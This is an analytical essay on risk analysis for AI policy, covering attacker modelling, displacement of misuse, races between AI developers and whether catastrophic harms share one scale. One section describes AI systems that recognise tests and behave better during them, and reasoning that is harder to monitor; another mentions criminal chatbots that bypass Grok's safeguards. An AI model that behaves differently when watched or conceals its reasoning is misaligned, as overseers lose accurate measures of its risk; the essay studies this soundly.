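These results depend on assumptions about the attacker. In Bier's basic model, the attacker observes every defence perfectly, makes a single attack and always picks the target that is best for him. His values do not depend on the defences, which rules out hackers who attack secure systems for the challenge. Bier does allow the attacker's values to differ from the defender's. She told the Center for Public Integrity, an American news organisation, that official threat assessments tended to assume that attackers want to maximise deaths or damage, when they might be content with publicity. *Hybrid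 defensive resource allocations in the face of partially strategic attackers* (Shan and Zhuang, 2013) also treats full rationality as a limiting assumption, and models attackers who are only partly strategic.

### Adversarial risk analysis

Game theory usually assumes common knowledge, meaning that each side knows the other's beliefs and values, or at least the probabilities the other assigns to them, and knows that the other knows. Terrorists and criminals conceal this information. David Ríos Insua and colleagues proposed adversarial risk analysis in 2009. *Insider threat modeling* (2019) describes it as an answer to this weakness in game theory and to conventional risk analysis's neglect of intelligent opponents.

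*Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (Banks, Gallego and colleagues, 2020) describes a method in which the analyst takes only the defender's side. She assigns probabilities to what the attacker wants, can do and believes. A computer draws thousands of possible attackers from these probabilities and works out what each would do. She uses the frequency of each attack in the simulation as her estimate of its probability. Because the attacker may see the defence and respond to it, she repeats the simulation for each possible defence, then chooses the one with the highest expected utility.

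In the warehouse example, suppose the defender knows everything except the attacker's cost, which she thinks is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 6. With guards at the warehouse, he attacks the hospital whenever his cost is below 4, which has a probability of two-thirds, so the expected loss is about 33. Without guards, he attacks the warehouse whenever his cost is below 5, and the expected loss is about 8, so she should send the guards home. If she instead thinks the range is 3.8 to 5, she should keep them, because the expected loss is about 8 with guards and 10 without.

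The method makes the defender's guesses explicit but still depends on them. *Computational Efficiency in Multivariate Adversarial Risk Analysis Models* (2021) notes that the defender has to assume a mathematical form for the attacker's utility. She must also guess how he makes decisions, which Banks and colleagues call concept uncertainty. He may ignore her reasoning altogether, or he may try to predict what she expects him to do. Studies suggest that people rarely take such reasoning beyond a second step, which limits the possibilities she has to consider. Even so, the authors admit that every version of the method takes significant effort.

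Brown and Cox would rely less on prediction. They recommend choosing defences that perform tolerably for every attack probability consistent with what the defender knows. They also recommend spending more on resilience, so that power grids and other systems keep working or recover quickly after any attack. Resilience also helps with accidents and storms. The defender no longer has to guess correctly where an attacker will strike, although the attacker can still look for the least resilient system.

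### Precaution against terrorism

Stern and Wiener apply risk-risk analysis to the American and British decision to invade Iraq in 2003. They argue that the US National Security Strategy of 2002 adopted the precautionary principle, because it called for action against emerging threats even if their time and place were uncertain. The two governments also shifted the burden of proof by requiring Iraq to show that it had no weapons of mass destruction. Stern and Wiener grant that such reasoning could justify a costly precaution, since a 1 percent yearly chance of an attack that kills 500,000 people amounts to 5,000 expected deaths a year.

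But the precaution could also affect the threat. An invasion might deter hostile governments, or it might anger people and help terrorist groups recruit. Stern and Wiener could not tell whether the war had raised or lowered the risk of terrorism overall. They give a clearer case from Israel, which stopped demolishing the homes of militants' relatives after its own analysts found that the policy inspired more terrorism.

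The economic studies of the war that they review left out this response. One study, made before the invasion, forecast costs of $125 billion and 35,000 deaths over 30 years. A later one estimated costs of $268 billion and about 32,000 deaths within the first three years. Neither estimated how much the war might increase terrorism, although reducing terrorism was one of its main purposes.

Stern and Wiener want a White House office to review counterterrorism measures in advance, as one already does for environmental rules. Such a review could have required officials to state what response they expected, which would have made it harder to hide an assumption that there would be none. It would not have produced a reliable figure for recruitment.

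### Displacement of AI misuse

An AI company can train a model to refuse dangerous requests and can close the accounts of people who make them. Those people may then give up, find a way around the safeguards, or use another model. In June 2025, *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral*, a report by the security company Cato Networks, described two uncensored chatbots offered for sale on a criminal forum. One used Mixtral, whose weights anyone can download and run without a company's controls. The other bypassed the safeguards on Grok, which its developer runs as a commercial service. The report is evidence that displacement is possible, but it does not show how common it is, because it does not record how many customers had first tried a stricter model.

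In the formula for the two routes, the benefit of a company's safeguards also depends on how many of the people it turns away switch to an open-weight model, and how much harm they can do with it. If half of them switch and can do 80 percent as much harm, the safeguards keep 60 percent of their apparent benefit. If all of them switch and can do 95 percent as much harm, only 5 percent remains. The first case seems more likely for people acting on impulse, and the second for an organised group with technical skill. Since such a group could also do the most damage, the average rate of switching may be a poor guide to the harm that remains.

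The gap between open and closed models also limits how long the protection lasts. Epoch AI, a research group, put the average lag at about three months in *Open-weight models lag state-of-the-art by around 3 months on average* (2025). Refusing a dangerous request may therefore only postpone the harm. The delay is still useful if defenders use it to repair vulnerable software or prepare for an outbreak. It is much less useful if they do nothing or cannot prepare for the harm.

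Displacement can also make misuse harder to detect. A company can look for signs of an attack in the way people use its service, and warn the intended victims. It cannot see what people do with a downloaded model on their own computers. A company that bans a suspicious user at once may therefore lose the chance to learn what that person is planning, though this does not make refusals a mistake.

Export controls on AI chips have met similar responses. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimates that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Companies also responded within the law. The American chipmaker Nvidia designed the H800 chip to comply with the first controls, and the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 2,000 H800s to train the model underlying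 its January 2025 model, R1.

These responses weakened the controls, but the controls may still have had some effect. Smuggled chips cost more and come without the maker's support, and DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that the chip bans were a bigger problem for the company than a lack of money. A fair assessment would compare China's computing power with what it would have been without the controls. Counting smuggled chips measures only part of the response. The controls also give Chinese companies a reason to make their own chips, which could eventually cancel much of the effect.

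Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argue that people who think only about misuse and accidents tend to look for one person or company whose behaviour should change, but that in many situations this change would barely affect the risk. They recommend also looking at the circumstances that make the harm likely, and they favour shared rules where action by one party would fail. For misuse, that could mean common safeguards across companies, so that someone refused by one company cannot simply go to another. These safeguards would still not affect copies of open-weight models that people already have.

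The same objection applies to the one-year delay. If other developers release equally capable models after three months, holding back one company's model protects against misuse for about three months rather than a year. This estimate does not account for whether the delay makes rivals hurry. It also assumes that misusers can do as much with the other models, which may be untrue if the delayed model has an unusual ability.

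### When an AI system recognises a test

A pill has the same chemical effects whether or not it is part of a trial, but an AI system may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. The test itself may therefore affect the measured risk. Training may have taught the system to be more careful in situations that look like tests, even if it has no hidden plan.

Suppose a model behaves dangerously in 10 percent of real situations of a certain kind. If it recognises half of the tests and behaves well in those, the measured rate is 5 percent. If a later version recognises 90 percent of the tests, the measured rate falls to 1 percent. The developer might conclude that the new version is five times safer, although its behaviour in real use has not changed. The measured rate can also be too high, if a model mistakes a test for a harmless exercise and takes risks it would otherwise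 avoid.

Testers could correct the result if they knew how often the model recognised a test. One way to find out is to read the reasoning it writes before it answers, but this is becoming less reliable. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that the most capable models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. It adds that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning. These findings concern oversight in general and do not show how often models change their behaviour during tests, but they make such changes harder to rule out.

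When models can recognise tests, waiting for more tests is also less valuable. In the earlier two-period example, a year of testing was worthwhile if the test caught more than one in fifteen dangerous models, or about 7 percent. Suppose 95 percent of dangerous models recognise the test and behave well, and the test catches 90 percent of the rest. It then catches only 4.5 percent of all dangerous models, and the regulator would do better to release the model at once or, preferably, to spend the year developing a better test.

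## Races between AI developers

A rival developer may want everyone to slow down and, unlike an attacker, isn't trying to defeat precautions. But each developer chooses its speed partly by guessing what the others will do. According to a transcript of the podcast The AI Daily Brief, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei said that AI companies can't slow down because geopolitical adversaries are building the same technology at a similar pace.

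If a rival expects a country to wait for a safety test, the rival might feel safe enough to wait too, or might see a chance to win. If the rival expects the country to hurry, it has a strong reason to hurry as well. Someone who argues in public that delay would hand victory to the rival also gives the rival reason to expect the country to hurry.

### Cutting safety to stay ahead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents an early mathematical model of such a race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. A winner with a safety level of 0.8 has an 80 percent chance of success and a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster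 is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between the teams. If e is 1, a team considers its rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, the stronger leads by 0.3, and their enmity, e, is 1. If the stronger team took every precaution, the weaker could overtake it by lowering its own safety to just under 0.7. The weaker team would then have nearly a 70 percent chance of success, which it prefers to losing. To prevent this, the stronger team has to lower its safety to 0.3. It still wins, but with a 70 percent chance of disaster, and it runs that risk only because of what the weaker team would otherwise do. In general, the winner's safety is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1, so halving e here would double the winner's safety to 0.6.

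If each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the average risk of disaster is 67 percent with two fully hostile teams and 83 percent with five. Halving the enmity between two teams lowers the risk from 67 to 42 percent. The risk for two fully hostile teams would also be lower, at 50 percent, if neither knew anything about its own capability or the other's, because teams that know they are in a close race have more reason to cut corners.

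Each team in this model chooses its safety once, so nobody can see a rival slow down and respond.

### Why a worse catastrophe may not deter

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, asks when a developer should deploy AGI if a rival may do so first. There are two players. The first to deploy is the leader and the other is the follower. With probability π the system is safe, and its value V goes to the leader, except for a share S that goes to the follower. With probability 1 − π there is a catastrophe, which costs each player D. The leader also pays a cost I. The average payoffs are

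leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D.

The term (1 − π)D is the same in both payoffs, because a global catastrophe harms the player who held back just as much. It therefore cancels out when a player subtracts one payoff from the other, and being first is better whenever V exceeds I/[(1 − 2S)π].

Suppose V is 100, the system is 80 percent likely to be safe, each player loses 1,000 in a catastrophe, the leader loses another 10 regardless of the outcome, and the follower gets no share of V. The expected payoff is 80 − 200 − 10 = −130 from deploying first and −200 from letting the rival deploy. The player expects a loss either way and deploys to make it smaller. If the catastrophe were ten times as bad, the payoffs would be −1,930 and −2,000, and deploying first would still be better by 70.

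Tan calls the range in which players deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region". In the example, it runs from a V of 12.5, where being first becomes advantageous, to 262.5, where the leader would break even. A planner who counted the catastrophe's harm to both players would wait until V reached 512.5. A worse catastrophe raises the break-even point and the planner's threshold but not the region's lower limit, so the region grows. Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, in which a country that doesn't strike first can expect to survive, so a more destructive war is a stronger reason to hold back.

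A worse catastrophe can even speed up the race if each player thinks itself the more careful one, though at most one of them can be right. If the player in the example thought the rival's system only 70 percent likely to be safe, letting the rival deploy would be worth −300, and the advantage of being first would rise from 70 to 170. The extra 100, which Tan calls the saviour premium, is D times the difference in safety.

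The cancellation assumes that somebody is about to deploy. Tan's condition compares being first with being second. It leaves out the case where both players wait, which would be worth 0 in the example and so better than either. He replies that the race is already under way and that a player should expect its rival to accelerate. He also thinks his result fits the behaviour of the United States and China, which sped up in 2024 and 2025 while experts were warning of disaster. But developers who thought the danger was small would have sped up too, so this is weak evidence for his explanation.

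### When mutual restraint is stable

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models a race in which both sides can hold back. Two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. The country that develops AGI first gets a payoff of A, and the other gets B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both lose c.

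Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 20 percent. The table gives a country's average payoff for a small shared cost and a larger one.

| Shared cost | Own choice | Rival stays at baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Baseline | 60 | 26 |
| 10 | Accelerate | 74 | 50 |
| 40 | Baseline | 60 | −4 |
| 40 | Accelerate | 44 | 20 |

When the shared cost c is 10, each country does better by accelerating, whatever its rival does. Both accelerate and get 50 each, although they could have had 60 each by staying at baseline. This is the prisoner's dilemma of the title. Mutual restraint becomes stable when c exceeds (0.5 − x)(A − B), here 0.3 × 80 = 24, which is what a country gains from a better chance of being first. When c is 40, for example, a country whose rival stays at baseline does better by staying there too. Mutual acceleration is also stable, so the countries still have to settle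 on the better outcome. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma of this second kind, partly because racing would raise the risks of war between great powers and of losing control of the AI.

Tan's cancellation also appears here, in the column where the rival accelerates. The country then bears the shared harm, c, whatever it does, so it gains 24 by accelerating too, however large c is. The two papers therefore differ mainly over what each side expects the other to do. If a country thinks its rival will accelerate with probability q, accelerating is better when (1 − q)c is less than 24. This means q has to be above 40 percent if c is 40, and above 90 percent if c is 240. A worse catastrophe therefore strengthens the case for restraint unless a country is certain that its rival will accelerate, as Tan in effect assumes.

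Tan predicts that a limited AI disaster, or "warning shot", would not slow the race unless it led to new rules. In the model with two paces, a warning shot could also slow it by making both countries expect more harm, provided each could see that the other had also become more worried.

Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly, with some chance in each round that AGI arrives. A country that accelerates now may provoke the other into accelerating for good. If the pace doesn't affect what the countries earn before AGI, restraint is stable even at a shared cost of 10, as long as the chance of AGI arriving in any one round is below about 42 percent (10/24). Restraint becomes more fragile as AGI gets closer, and it works only if each country can tell when the other has accelerated.

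### Seeing a rival stop

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies how much this kind of detection matters. In the model, two firms each advance their technology steadily until they stop for good. A firm earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's does. Until both have stopped, there is a chance at every moment of a disaster that permanently ends all profits. Both firms know this chance, which rises as the more advanced firm's technology improves. Once both have stopped, the risk disappears and they keep earning from what they have already built.

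Suppose first that each firm sees immediately when the other stops. A firm gains by going further only if its profits would grow faster than the hazard shortens its expected future. At some point, this no longer holds even for a firm whose rival has just stopped at the same point. Each firm then knows that if it stops, its rival will see this and stop too, so neither goes further. The frontier therefore advances at least as far as a monopolist would take it, but no further than this point.

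In one of their examples, a firm that is level with its rival can raise its profits at a rate of 80 percent per unit of time, and 50 of those percentage points come from taking the rival's market share. The hazard starts at 20 percent per unit of time and reaches 80 percent after about 3.5 units, which is the latest the competing firms would stop. The earliest is about 1.9 units. If the firms could commit to stopping at the same time, neither would gain market share from the other, and they would stop after about 1 unit, when the hazard reached 30 percent. The total chance of disaster would be 22 percent, compared with 44 percent at the earliest competitive stopping time and 78 percent at the latest. Competing firms can therefore continue well past the point that is best for them, even with full information.

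Slow detection makes this worse. A firm that stops falls behind, and the danger continues until its rival notices. If the average delay is too long, neither firm gains by stopping first, and they may race until a disaster happens. If detection is fast enough, they always stop eventually, and the shorter the delay, the less they overshoot the upper limit.

Firms may also doubt that their rivals are sensible. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a rival may be a "crazy" type that never stops. (A rival that sincerely considered the technology safe would behave the same way, and informed people do disagree that much about AI.) Fudenberg and Koh consider a stage where each sensible firm would already like to stop if the other did. When firms have little trust that their rival is sensible, both race until disaster strikes. When trust is intermediate, sensible firms may stop together or race forever,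 and both outcomes are stable. When trust is high, a firm is willing to stop first if its rival seems unlikely to do so, which limits the chance that two sensible firms race forever.

With the numbers in the main example and an average detection delay of 2 units of time, trust is low if a firm thinks the chance that its rival is sensible is below about 9 percent, and high if it thinks the chance is above about 17 percent. At 50 percent, the chance that two sensible firms race forever is at most 4.4 percent. These thresholds are low because the technology is extremely dangerous. If the race continues, disaster strikes after 1 unit of time on average, so even a small chance of ending the race is valuable.

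Faster detection of whether a rival has stopped can make it harder for firms to stop, although very fast detection makes it easier. Suppose the firms have agreed to stop on a certain date. A suspicious firm could keep racing and stop only after confirming that its rival had stopped. If stopping together is worth 10 to a sensible firm with a sensible rival, cheating this way is worth about 4.1 when confirmation takes 4 units of time on average and 6.9 when it takes 1. Waiting also protects the firm from being the only one to stop. Quick confirmation therefore tempts both firms to wait, and if both wait, neither stops. When detection is faster still, a firm can risk stopping first, because its rival will soon notice and follow.

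If each firm thinks the other has about an 8 percent chance of being sensible, they can stop together if the average delay is more than about 2.3 units. If the delay is between 0.6 and 2.3 units, they always race to disaster. Below 0.6, a firm is willing to stop first. Better monitoring shortens the delay, so a modest improvement could do harm even where a large one would help.

The kind of information matters too. In Armstrong's model, the harmful information is about capability. Tan likewise thinks verification would calm a race in its early stages but could cause a sprint near the end, when the side that is behind sees that the other is about to deploy. This suggests that inspectors should report quickly whether a developer has stopped and reveal as little as possible about how close it is to finishing. That may be difficult, since one inspection of a data centre could show both.

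Two of Fudenberg and Koh's assumptions are doubtful for AI. Their main model assumes that the danger ends when the firms stop, but systems already in use may remain dangerous. In that case, a danger that is severe but no longer growing gives a firm no reason to stop, and a higher level of danger can prolong the race because the firm has less of a future to protect. The model also assumes that stopping is permanent, but a developer that delays for a year can resume. The threat of resuming could help firms stop early, or it could keep a race going past the upper limit.

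### Changing what the rival does

In the earlier tables for the one-year delay, the regulator's decision couldn't change whether rivals were reckless or cautious. This is a reasonable simplification if rivals ignore the policy. In a race, though, two regulators can each do the comparison correctly and both end up worse off. In the prisoner's dilemma above, accelerating gives each country 74 instead of 60 if the other holds back, and 50 instead of 26 if the other accelerates. A planner choosing for both would hold both back, since each would get 60 instead of 50, but neither country has a reason to hold back alone.

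A regulator can therefore gain more by changing the rival's incentives than by estimating its behaviour more precisely. If the country that finished second in that example received 70 instead of 20, accelerating would gain a country only 0.3 × 30 = 9, less than the shared cost of 10, and mutual restraint would be stable. A penalty of 15 for accelerating would have the same effect. A penalty above 24 would make restraint the better choice even against a rival that accelerated, so the countries would no longer need to trust each other. Verification doesn't change these payoffs directly, but it lets a country see whether its rival is holding back and makes penalties possible.

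A risk that falls on the developer who takes it deters unsafe development because it does not cancel out between competitors. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a race game in which the developer who cuts corners bears the risk. Among players who are either always safe or always unsafe, racing is the only stable outcome if the unsafe developer's chance of losing everything is below about 52 percent, and safety is the only stable outcome if that chance is above about 92 percent.

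Tan calculates that for a competing developer to wait as long as the planner would, its liability must be twice the loss that the catastrophe causes each player, or 2,000 in the example. The developer would have to put up the money before deployment, because nobody could collect it after an extinction. Tan accepts that no company or country could afford this for a global catastrophe, and considers liability more useful for disasters that people would survive.

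To raise the threshold for deployment to the planner's 512.5, the winner would have to give the follower about 49 percent of the prize. Giving the follower a tenth raises it only from 12.5 to 15.6. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adds a form of sharing to Armstrong's model: a windfall clause, which is an advance commitment to distribute extraordinary profits from AI. A government could impose such terms on its own companies, but rival countries would need a treaty, and the winner would have to honour it after gaining enough power to ignore it.

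### The Davos statements and the antitrust suit

In January 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, the heads of two leading AI companies said they would prefer to develop AI more slowly. According to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was willing to advocate a pause if every company and country joined in. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed that a slower pace would be better for the world, but said an "enforceable agreement" to slow down together was very hard to get.

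Transformer describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, while Fudenberg and Koh take it to suggest that each firm would slow down if its rivals did. The statements fit both descriptions, because players in both games prefer joint restraint to a joint race. The games differ in whether a company would secretly keep going once the others had stopped, and neither man's answer shows which it would do. A company that planned to keep going would also have good reason to tell its rivals that a pause was a good idea. Still, Amodei's remark about enforcement suggests that he did not expect goodwill to be enough.

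On 12 September, Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to slow down together for the sake of safety. Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued in a federal court in California. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that they allege the companies made an illegal deal that would reduce the value of subscriptions. They trace the alleged deal to a July statement in which senior staff at several companies acknowledged strong competitive pressure not to slow down alone. In that statement, according to Fortune (2026), the staff asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing AI, but did not ask any company to slow down at the time.

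The plaintiffs object to companies restraining themselves collectively, but not to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking the government for rules or an antitrust exemption. In the race models, slowing down alone is the option a company has least reason to choose, and a joint stop would help most. The plaintiffs measure the harm relative to the speed that competition would produce, but in Fudenberg and Koh's example competition produces a 44 to 78 percent chance of disaster.

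They are right, though, that the models leave out customers. The common stopping point in that example is the best one for the two firms' profits. Companies that agreed among themselves to slow down might choose a pace that saved them money or kept newcomers out. A slower pace would deny subscribers some benefits, and a fair comparison should count that loss along with the risk of catastrophe, which subscribers also face. A public authority could weigh both more credibly than the companies could.

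The suit may affect the race before any court rules on it. Companies that fear liability for talking to one another will find it harder to agree on a stopping date and check that the others keep to it. In his essay, Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that Altman saw no need to wait for an exemption before starting work, and that President Trump rejected the calls for regulation. A waiver would make it easier for American companies to slow down together, but it would not bind the foreign competitors Amodei cited as the reason for not slowing down.

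## Whether AI risks can be measured on one scale

In the race models, every outcome has a value on a single scale, where winning might be worth 100 and a catastrophe −1,000. A regulator considering a one-year delay has no such scale. She may have to compare extinction, an attack that kills millions and a lasting concentration of power, and people disagree about how bad each is relative to the others. Two harms are commensurable if people can measure both on one scale. Some critics of risk-risk analysis argue that the worst AI risks are not commensurable, and that comparing them as if they were is misleading.

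### What incommensurability means

In *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, the philosopher Ruth Chang (2013) recommends keeping the word "incommensurable" for values that have no common unit. Fairness and pleasure, for instance, share no unit in which fairness is worth 20 more than pleasure, or three times as much. People can often rank two harms without a common unit. Almost everyone would agree that an epidemic that kills a million people is worse than a leak of a thousand people's shopping records, even though nobody has a unit that measures both deaths and privacy.

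A much stronger claim is that nobody could rank two harms, however much they knew about them. Chang calls such harms incomparable. People may also be able to rank some harms, but only roughly. The philosopher Derek Parfit suggested that people can compare two poets more precisely than a poet and a historian. Similarly, two epidemics are easier to compare than an epidemic and a coup.

The lack of a common unit is already a problem for cost-benefit analysis. Chang points out that if no single unit measures everything of value, a government can't accurately express in dollars both the lives a safety rule saves and the price of the equipment. But a ranking or a rough range may be enough to make a choice. Aristotle denied that money measures all value, but hinted that it might do so well enough for practical purposes.

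Some people also call two harms incommensurable when one outweighs any amount of the other, although such harms can be ranked. If extinction outweighed any number of lesser harms, a regulator would know which outcome was worst. But she would also have to treat a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction as worse than the certain deaths of millions, unless she ignored extinction risks below some probability.

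### The small-improvement argument

The philosopher Joseph Raz imagined a person who could succeed as either a lawyer or a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. If they were equally good, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, but it does not seem to be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives the general argument. If A is neither better nor worse than B, and a slightly improved A is still not better than B, then A and B are not equally good either.

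Suppose a regulator can fund only one of two safeguards. Without the first, criminals will use an AI model to start an epidemic that kills 100,000 people. Without the second, a government will use the model to cancel elections and rule a country of ten million people unchecked for 20 years. The regulator cannot say that either outcome is worse. If they were equally bad, an epidemic that killed 99,000 people would have to be less bad than the dictatorship. Yet she may be just as unsure how that smaller epidemic compares with the dictatorship, even though a thousand lives matter a great deal.

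One objection to the argument is that one outcome may be worse, but the regulator has not thought enough to see which. Another is that "worse" may be vague in the way "bald" is. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, even after we count their hairs. If comparing the dictatorship with the epidemic is a similar borderline case, there is no fact about whether the dictatorship is worse.

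Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, argues instead for a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good. Two things are "on a par" when they are comparable but none of the other three relations holds between them. Her example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. She imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, that runs from Michelangelo to someone clearly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with the final sculptor, and she thinks a small change in one respect cannot make comparable things incomparable. He must therefore be comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo.

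The same reasoning applies to the epidemic. An epidemic that kills one person is clearly less bad than 20 years of dictatorship, and adding deaths one at a time should never make the two incomparable. But small changes can add up, just as losing one hair never seems to make a man bald, though losing all of them does.

A regulator can compare some risks without settling this debate. Suppose she thinks the dictatorship is as bad as somewhere between 10,000 and 1 million deaths, and can't narrow the range. She can still conclude that an epidemic that kills 5 million people is worse and one that kills 2,000 is less bad. She can't rank an epidemic that kills 100,000, and reducing the toll to 99,000 wouldn't change that. A rough scale like this supports a risk-risk comparison when the difference between the harms is large.

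### The charge of false commensurability

The critics' case has four steps:

1. Risk-risk analysis needs a common measure for the risks it compares.
2. Extinction, mass-casualty misuse and a lasting concentration of power have no agreed common measure.
3. Any number an analyst uses to compare them therefore hides a value judgement.
4. The comparison therefore misleads the people who rely on it.

(Duncan McLaren has made a related criticism of risk-risk analysis for solar geoengineering.)

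Risk-risk analysis does not always need a common measure, and Wiener gives no formula for combining his seven attributes. In a risk offset, such as when a delay lets a rival build the misaligned system instead, the harms are of the same type, so the regulator can compare their probabilities. The comparison becomes difficult when the harms are of different types. The earlier calculations for the delay avoided this difficulty by assuming that all catastrophes were equally bad.

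The critics are right that no measure is generally accepted. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) lists economic damage from cyberattacks, deaths from weapons, loss of public trust and violations of rights, and says these "may seem incommensurable" when someone tries to add them up. But some of the harms overlap. Extinction and a large attack both kill people, so a count of deaths includes much of what is bad about each, though very little of what is bad about a dictatorship.

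Analysts can use numbers without hiding their value judgements. If an analyst states that she has treated a permanent dictatorship as half as bad as extinction, others can see that judgement and reject it. But analysts often leave such judgements out. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* reports that participants at a meeting on AI risk thresholds acknowledged that the thresholds are "laden with value judgements", and adds that a preference for numbers can conceal this.

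The comparison is more likely to mislead the more its result depends on the measure used. If every reasonable measure ranked the risks the same way, the choice of measure would hardly matter.

### Three harms and four measures

The table compares the average loss from three invented harms: the certain deaths of 10 million people, a 0.1 percent chance of human extinction, and a 5 percent chance of a permanent world dictatorship that kills nobody. It assumes a population of 8.2 billion and that 10¹⁶ people could live in the future. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) takes the second figure, a low estimate for a humanity that stays on Earth, from earlier work.

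| Measure | 10 million deaths | 0.1% chance of extinction | 5% chance of dictatorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present lives lost | 10 million | 8.2 million | 0 |
| Present and future lives lost | about 10 million | 10 trillion | 0 |
| Living people who lose their freedom | 10 million | 8.2 million | 410 million |
| Chance of existential catastrophe | 0 | 0.1% | 5% |

The second row assumes that the population recovers from the 10 million deaths. The third row counts the dead as having lost their freedom and treats everyone alive today as free, which overstates how many people are. Under these assumptions, the four measures rank the three harms in four different orders. The 10 million deaths are the worst harm when measured by present lives, but score zero as existential risk.

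There is a good case for each measure. Lives are easy to count, and counting them treats everyone equally. Counting life-years also takes into account how much life each victim loses, which can change the ranking again. If the 10 million victims were old, with 10 years left on average, they would lose 100 million life-years. The extinction risk would account for 328 million, at an average of 40 years per person.

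Measuring harms in money lets analysts compare them with the cost of preventing them and with the benefits people forgo. It also exposes inconsistencies, such as a government spending far more to prevent one death than another. In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) notes that the American government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and wants it to require the same for the most severe AI risks.

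But what people will pay for safety depends on how much money they have. If the 10 million victims could pay only a tenth of the world average, their deaths would count for a tenth as much, and the extinction risk would look worse by comparison. An analyst can avoid this by putting the same price on every life, but that is just counting lives and multiplying by a constant. The dismal theorem also implies that the price of preventing the end of civilisation may have no limit.

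Existential risk is the most ambitious attempt to put different risks on one scale. Bostrom's definition covers both extinction and a permanent loss of humanity's potential, so a permanent dictatorship can count alongside an asteroid impact that kills everyone. Cremer and Kemp object that this definition ties the study of existential risk to the values of a small group. Bostrom's classification would also count it as an existential catastrophe if humanity lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without major technological progress. Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people would put that in the same category as a nuclear war that killed everyone.

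Cremer and Kemp would separate the study of how catastrophes happen from the question of what makes them bad. That is sensible for researchers who estimate probabilities, but a regulator choosing between a risk of extinction and a risk of dictatorship needs an answer to both questions. Cremer and Kemp also accept that an unpopular moral view may be correct. Their better argument is that a few people should not impose such a view on everyone else while so much is uncertain.

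The table may exaggerate how much people would disagree, because they can often rank two harms without an exact exchange rate. The 5 percent chance of a permanent world dictatorship is 50 times the 0.1 percent chance of extinction, so dictatorship is the greater risk for anyone who thinks it is more than a fiftieth as bad as extinction. The extinction risk is worse than the 10 million deaths if extinction is worse than 10 billion deaths. That is 22 percent more than the number of people alive, so a modest concern for future generations is enough. The dictatorship risk is worse than the 10 million deaths if dictatorship is worse than 200 million deaths. People whose exchange rates differed a hundredfold could still agree on all three comparisons.

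### Comparing without a common scale

A regulator with no exchange rates between harms can still narrow her options. Suppose she scores three policies from 0 to 10 on how well they protect against each harm. The scores are again invented.

| Policy | Extinction | Mass-casualty misuse | Concentration of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release the model | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Delay it for a year | 7 | 6 | 2 |
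| Release it to a few supervised users | 5 | 7 | 5 |

The analyst can begin by checking whether any policy dominates another, meaning that it is at least as good for every harm and better for at least one. A risk-superior move dominates the status quo in this sense when only the target and countervailing risks are counted. No policy in the table dominates another, because full release is best for the distribution of power. If she had left that harm out, both alternatives would have dominated full release. Dominance therefore becomes rarer as the list of harms grows, and forgetting a harm can make one policy seem to dominate another when it does not.

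She can also set a threshold for each harm. If every policy must score at least 4 on each one, only the supervised release passes. This avoids trading one harm against another, but it can exclude a policy that narrowly misses one threshold and is far better on all the others. It also fails if no policy passes, as happened when the regulator applied Price's aviation standard to the delay.

A red line is a threshold that allows no exceptions. In AI policy it usually means a capability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) traces the idea to arms control, humanitarian law and the ethics of absolute constraints. Nobody has to put a value on a harm that is forbidden outright. But a red line gives little guidance to a country that could stop a rival from crossing it only by taking a grave risk of its own. Absolute precaution also conflicts with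 trade-offs even if values are incommensurable, because Stewart's theorem does not require a full ranking.

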